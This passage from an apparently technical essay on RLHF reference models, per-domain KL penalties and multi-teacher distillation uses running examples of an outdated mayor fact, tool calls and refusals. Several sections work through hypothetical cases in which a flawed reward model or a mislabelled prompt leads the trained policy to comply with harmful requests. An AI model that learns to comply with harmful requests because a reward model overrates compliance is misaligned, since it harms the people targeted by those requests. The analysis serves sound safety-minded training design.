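A developer can also average the two models' weights and use the result as the reference, which needs no more memory than a single model. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) averaged two SFT models trained on the same data with different random seeds, started RL from one of them, and compared the averaged reference with the usual one. The averaged reference won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons across three models and three benchmarks, with ties counted as half a win.

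Using two separate KL penalties, one for each SFT model, did slightly worse than ordinary RLHF, with win rates of 47% and 48% on two benchmarks. Using only the second SFT model as the reference gave a win rate of just 43%. Both SFT models were trained on the same data, so a reference can hold back training simply because the policy did not start from it.

This mismatch can also make responses too short. With a high β, the averaged reference drove response length toward zero, since an empty response has no log-ratios to penalize. The same could happen with any reference that differs from the starting policy, including an outdated one.

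Averaging weights is related to the geometric mean. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* that when models stay close to a common ancestor, adding their weight changes approximately adds their log-ratios. A model halfway between the old model and its updated descendant should therefore give the new mayor's name a probability of about 3%, as the geometric mean does.

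The approximation does not explain why the averaged reference beat two separate penalties in *SALSA*. One possible reason is that the averaged model had higher rewards than either original even before RL. The two SFT models were equally recent, so the experiment doesn't show what averaging would do to knowledge that only one model has.

### Choosing a teacher for each prompt

Many developers now train several specialists and distil them into one student, choosing one teacher for each prompt by its subject instead of mixing models on the same prompt. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve. Only one teacher scores each response, so adding teachers does not increase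 the computation for scoring.

The results are encouraging when the subject labels fit. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most domains. But the label also determines which teacher's weaknesses the student copies. With two teachers like Beam's, a harmful request labelled as an agent task could go to a teacher with little safety training, and the student might learn to comply.

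Assigning doubtful prompts to each teacher half of the time is not a safe compromise. The reverse KL losses, averaged over many updates, again penalize distance from the geometric mean. If one teacher predates the election, the student would learn to name the new mayor only about 3% of the time.

*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how much the teacher's most probable next tokens overlap with the student's, and treats low overlap as a sign that the student will have trouble using the teacher's signal. Low overlap could also reveal a prompt assigned to an outdated teacher, although a good teacher with something new to teach might produce low overlap too.

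The subject labels may matter less if specialists can be merged directly. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues show that when specialists are close to a common ancestor, the optimum of distilling from several of them is approximately a weighted average of their parameters. Each teacher gets the most weight on the parameters that most affect its predictions on its own prompts. An old teacher used only for packing lists and limericks should therefore have little influence on the parameters that store the mayor's name. This fits the Thinking Machines result, in which knowledge of company documents survived distillation on general chat.

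In one test with SmolLM3-3B, a merge of specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction-following averaged 32.5, compared with 30.9 for a student distilled for 600 steps. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns of a "see-saw effect" in which merging improves one skill at the expense of another. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the merging weights that minimized the error in the worst-fitting domain. Their method required prompts but no correct answers.

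### A different β for each domain

A developer using a single reference can still vary the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one RL stage. DeepSeek found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for some, such as mathematics. The report gives no values of β or scores for the comparison.

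The β chosen for a domain can be too high or too low. *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised β to 0.04 in a long mathematics run, which delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. A domain with reliable rewards may therefore still need another source of stability if the developer removes the penalty.

Mislabelling individual prompts is another risk. Suppose β is 0.1 for chat and 0.001 for tool use. If a weather question is labelled as chat, the optimal policy calls the tool only 2% of the time, as in the earlier table. Suppose instead that a harmful request is labelled as tool use, the old model complies with it 2% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores compliance 0.2 higher than refusal. The optimal policy would comply 13% of the time with the chat β of 0.1, but almost always with the tool-use β of 0.001.

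DeepSeek also corrected the k3 estimator, which could produce very large updates toward obsolete answers. The correction multiplies k3 by the ratio between the current policy and the policy that wrote the samples. Right after sampling, when the two policies are equal, the push has strength ln(π/π_ref), the same as k1 in the reward. In the earlier example, the correction reduces the push back toward "Abbott" from 989 to 6.9 but increases the push against the tool call from 1.0 to 13.8. In domains that keep the penalty, the correction makes training more stable but makes an outdated reference push harder against behaviour that is very rare under that reference.

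### Penalizing only general prompts

A stricter version removes the penalty from new tasks and applies it only to a separate set of general prompts:

average reward on new tasks − β · (average KL(π‖π_0) on general prompts)

The policy can then learn a new tool without a penalty on each call, while the penalty on general prompts keeps its writing and ordinary conversation close to the old model. Whoever selects those prompts decides where the old model is still right. The earlier bound of √(KL/2) applies directly here because the developer controls the divergence on the same prompts where behaviour should not change.

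A wrong choice of prompt does more harm here than under an ordinary penalty, because the general prompts have no reward. For any positive β, the optimal policy on each of them is exactly the old model. If "Who is the mayor?" is in the general set, no reward offsets the pull toward the obsolete name.

A developer can look for such mistakes before training by running the old and newer models on the general prompts and reviewing the ones where the two models diverge most. The developer then needs a person or a current source to determine which model is right.

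The opposite mistake is to leave out a skill that needs protection. Because skills share weights, training on tool use can change refusals, and the change would not show up on a general set without harmful requests.

### Pretraining data as an anchor

The anchor can also be text instead of a model. As described earlier, mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's RL restored skills that a much larger β had failed to restore. The extra loss is the usual one for pretraining, and it splits into two parts:

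−E_data[ln π] = H(data) + KL(data‖π)

H(data) is the entropy of the text, which training cannot change. The remaining term is a forward KL divergence from the text to the policy, so it penalizes new behaviour only indirectly. The text can also be updated one document at a time, unlike an old model.

The developer now decides which documents are still accurate. If most of the pages about the town predate the election and carry no date, the loss will favour "Abbott" in similar contexts. Removing every old page would go too far, because the model should still know who was mayor in earlier years. Adding dates and current articles lets it learn both the past and current mayors.

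Ordinary web text is a poor anchor for assistant behaviour because it contains few examples of refusals or of a particular tool's request format. He, Qu and colleagues note that some methods replace the reference model with an SFT loss on chosen responses. This loss protects the behaviour those responses demonstrate, so outdated responses cause the same problem as an outdated reference model.

### A choice for each running example

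For the new fact, the arithmetic mean over whole responses is a reasonable default when the developer can't sort prompts by date. Suppose a learned reward model scores the new mayor's name 0.1 above the old one and β is 0.02. The optimal policy gives the correct name 1.5% of the time with the old reference, 82% with the geometric mean and 99% with the arithmetic mean. However, if the newer model learned a false rumour, the arithmetic mean also lets the policy repeat it with little penalty, so the reward needs to be based on checked answers. When the developer can identify questions about events after the old model's cutoff, the newer model alone is a better reference for those questions.

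For **refusals**, the arithmetic mean is a bad choice if the old model complies with harmful requests. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores compliance 0.2 higher than refusal and β is 0.1. With the probabilities in the first table, the optimal policy refuses 11% of the time under the arithmetic mean, 2% under the geometric mean and 72% with the newer model alone. Raising β to 1 on harmful prompts increases the refusal rate with the newer model alone to 94%. A strong penalty does little harm on these prompts because the newer model already behaves as the developer wants.

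The geometric mean becomes the better choice if the old model refuses harmful requests reliably and the newer one no longer does. If the old model complies with 0.1% of such requests and the newer one with 40%, their geometric mean complies with 2.5% and their arithmetic mean with 20%. On prompts known to be harmful, the old model alone would be better still. The refusal tests suggested for refresh gates can show which model to use.

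Tool calls least need the reference's protection because a program can check their format and whether they worked. If SFT has already taught the policy to make the call, a β of 0.001 or zero on tool tasks is low enough to let the policy keep it. The old model can still serve as the reference on general prompts that need no tool, where it would discourage needless calls, but that set should exclude prompts that might need the tool.

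Some requests belong to all three groups. If a user asks an assistant to look up the new mayor's home address and send a threat there, the request involves a recent fact and a tool, but the assistant should refuse. The program that assigns references and penalties should therefore check for harm first, and only then for tools or recent events.
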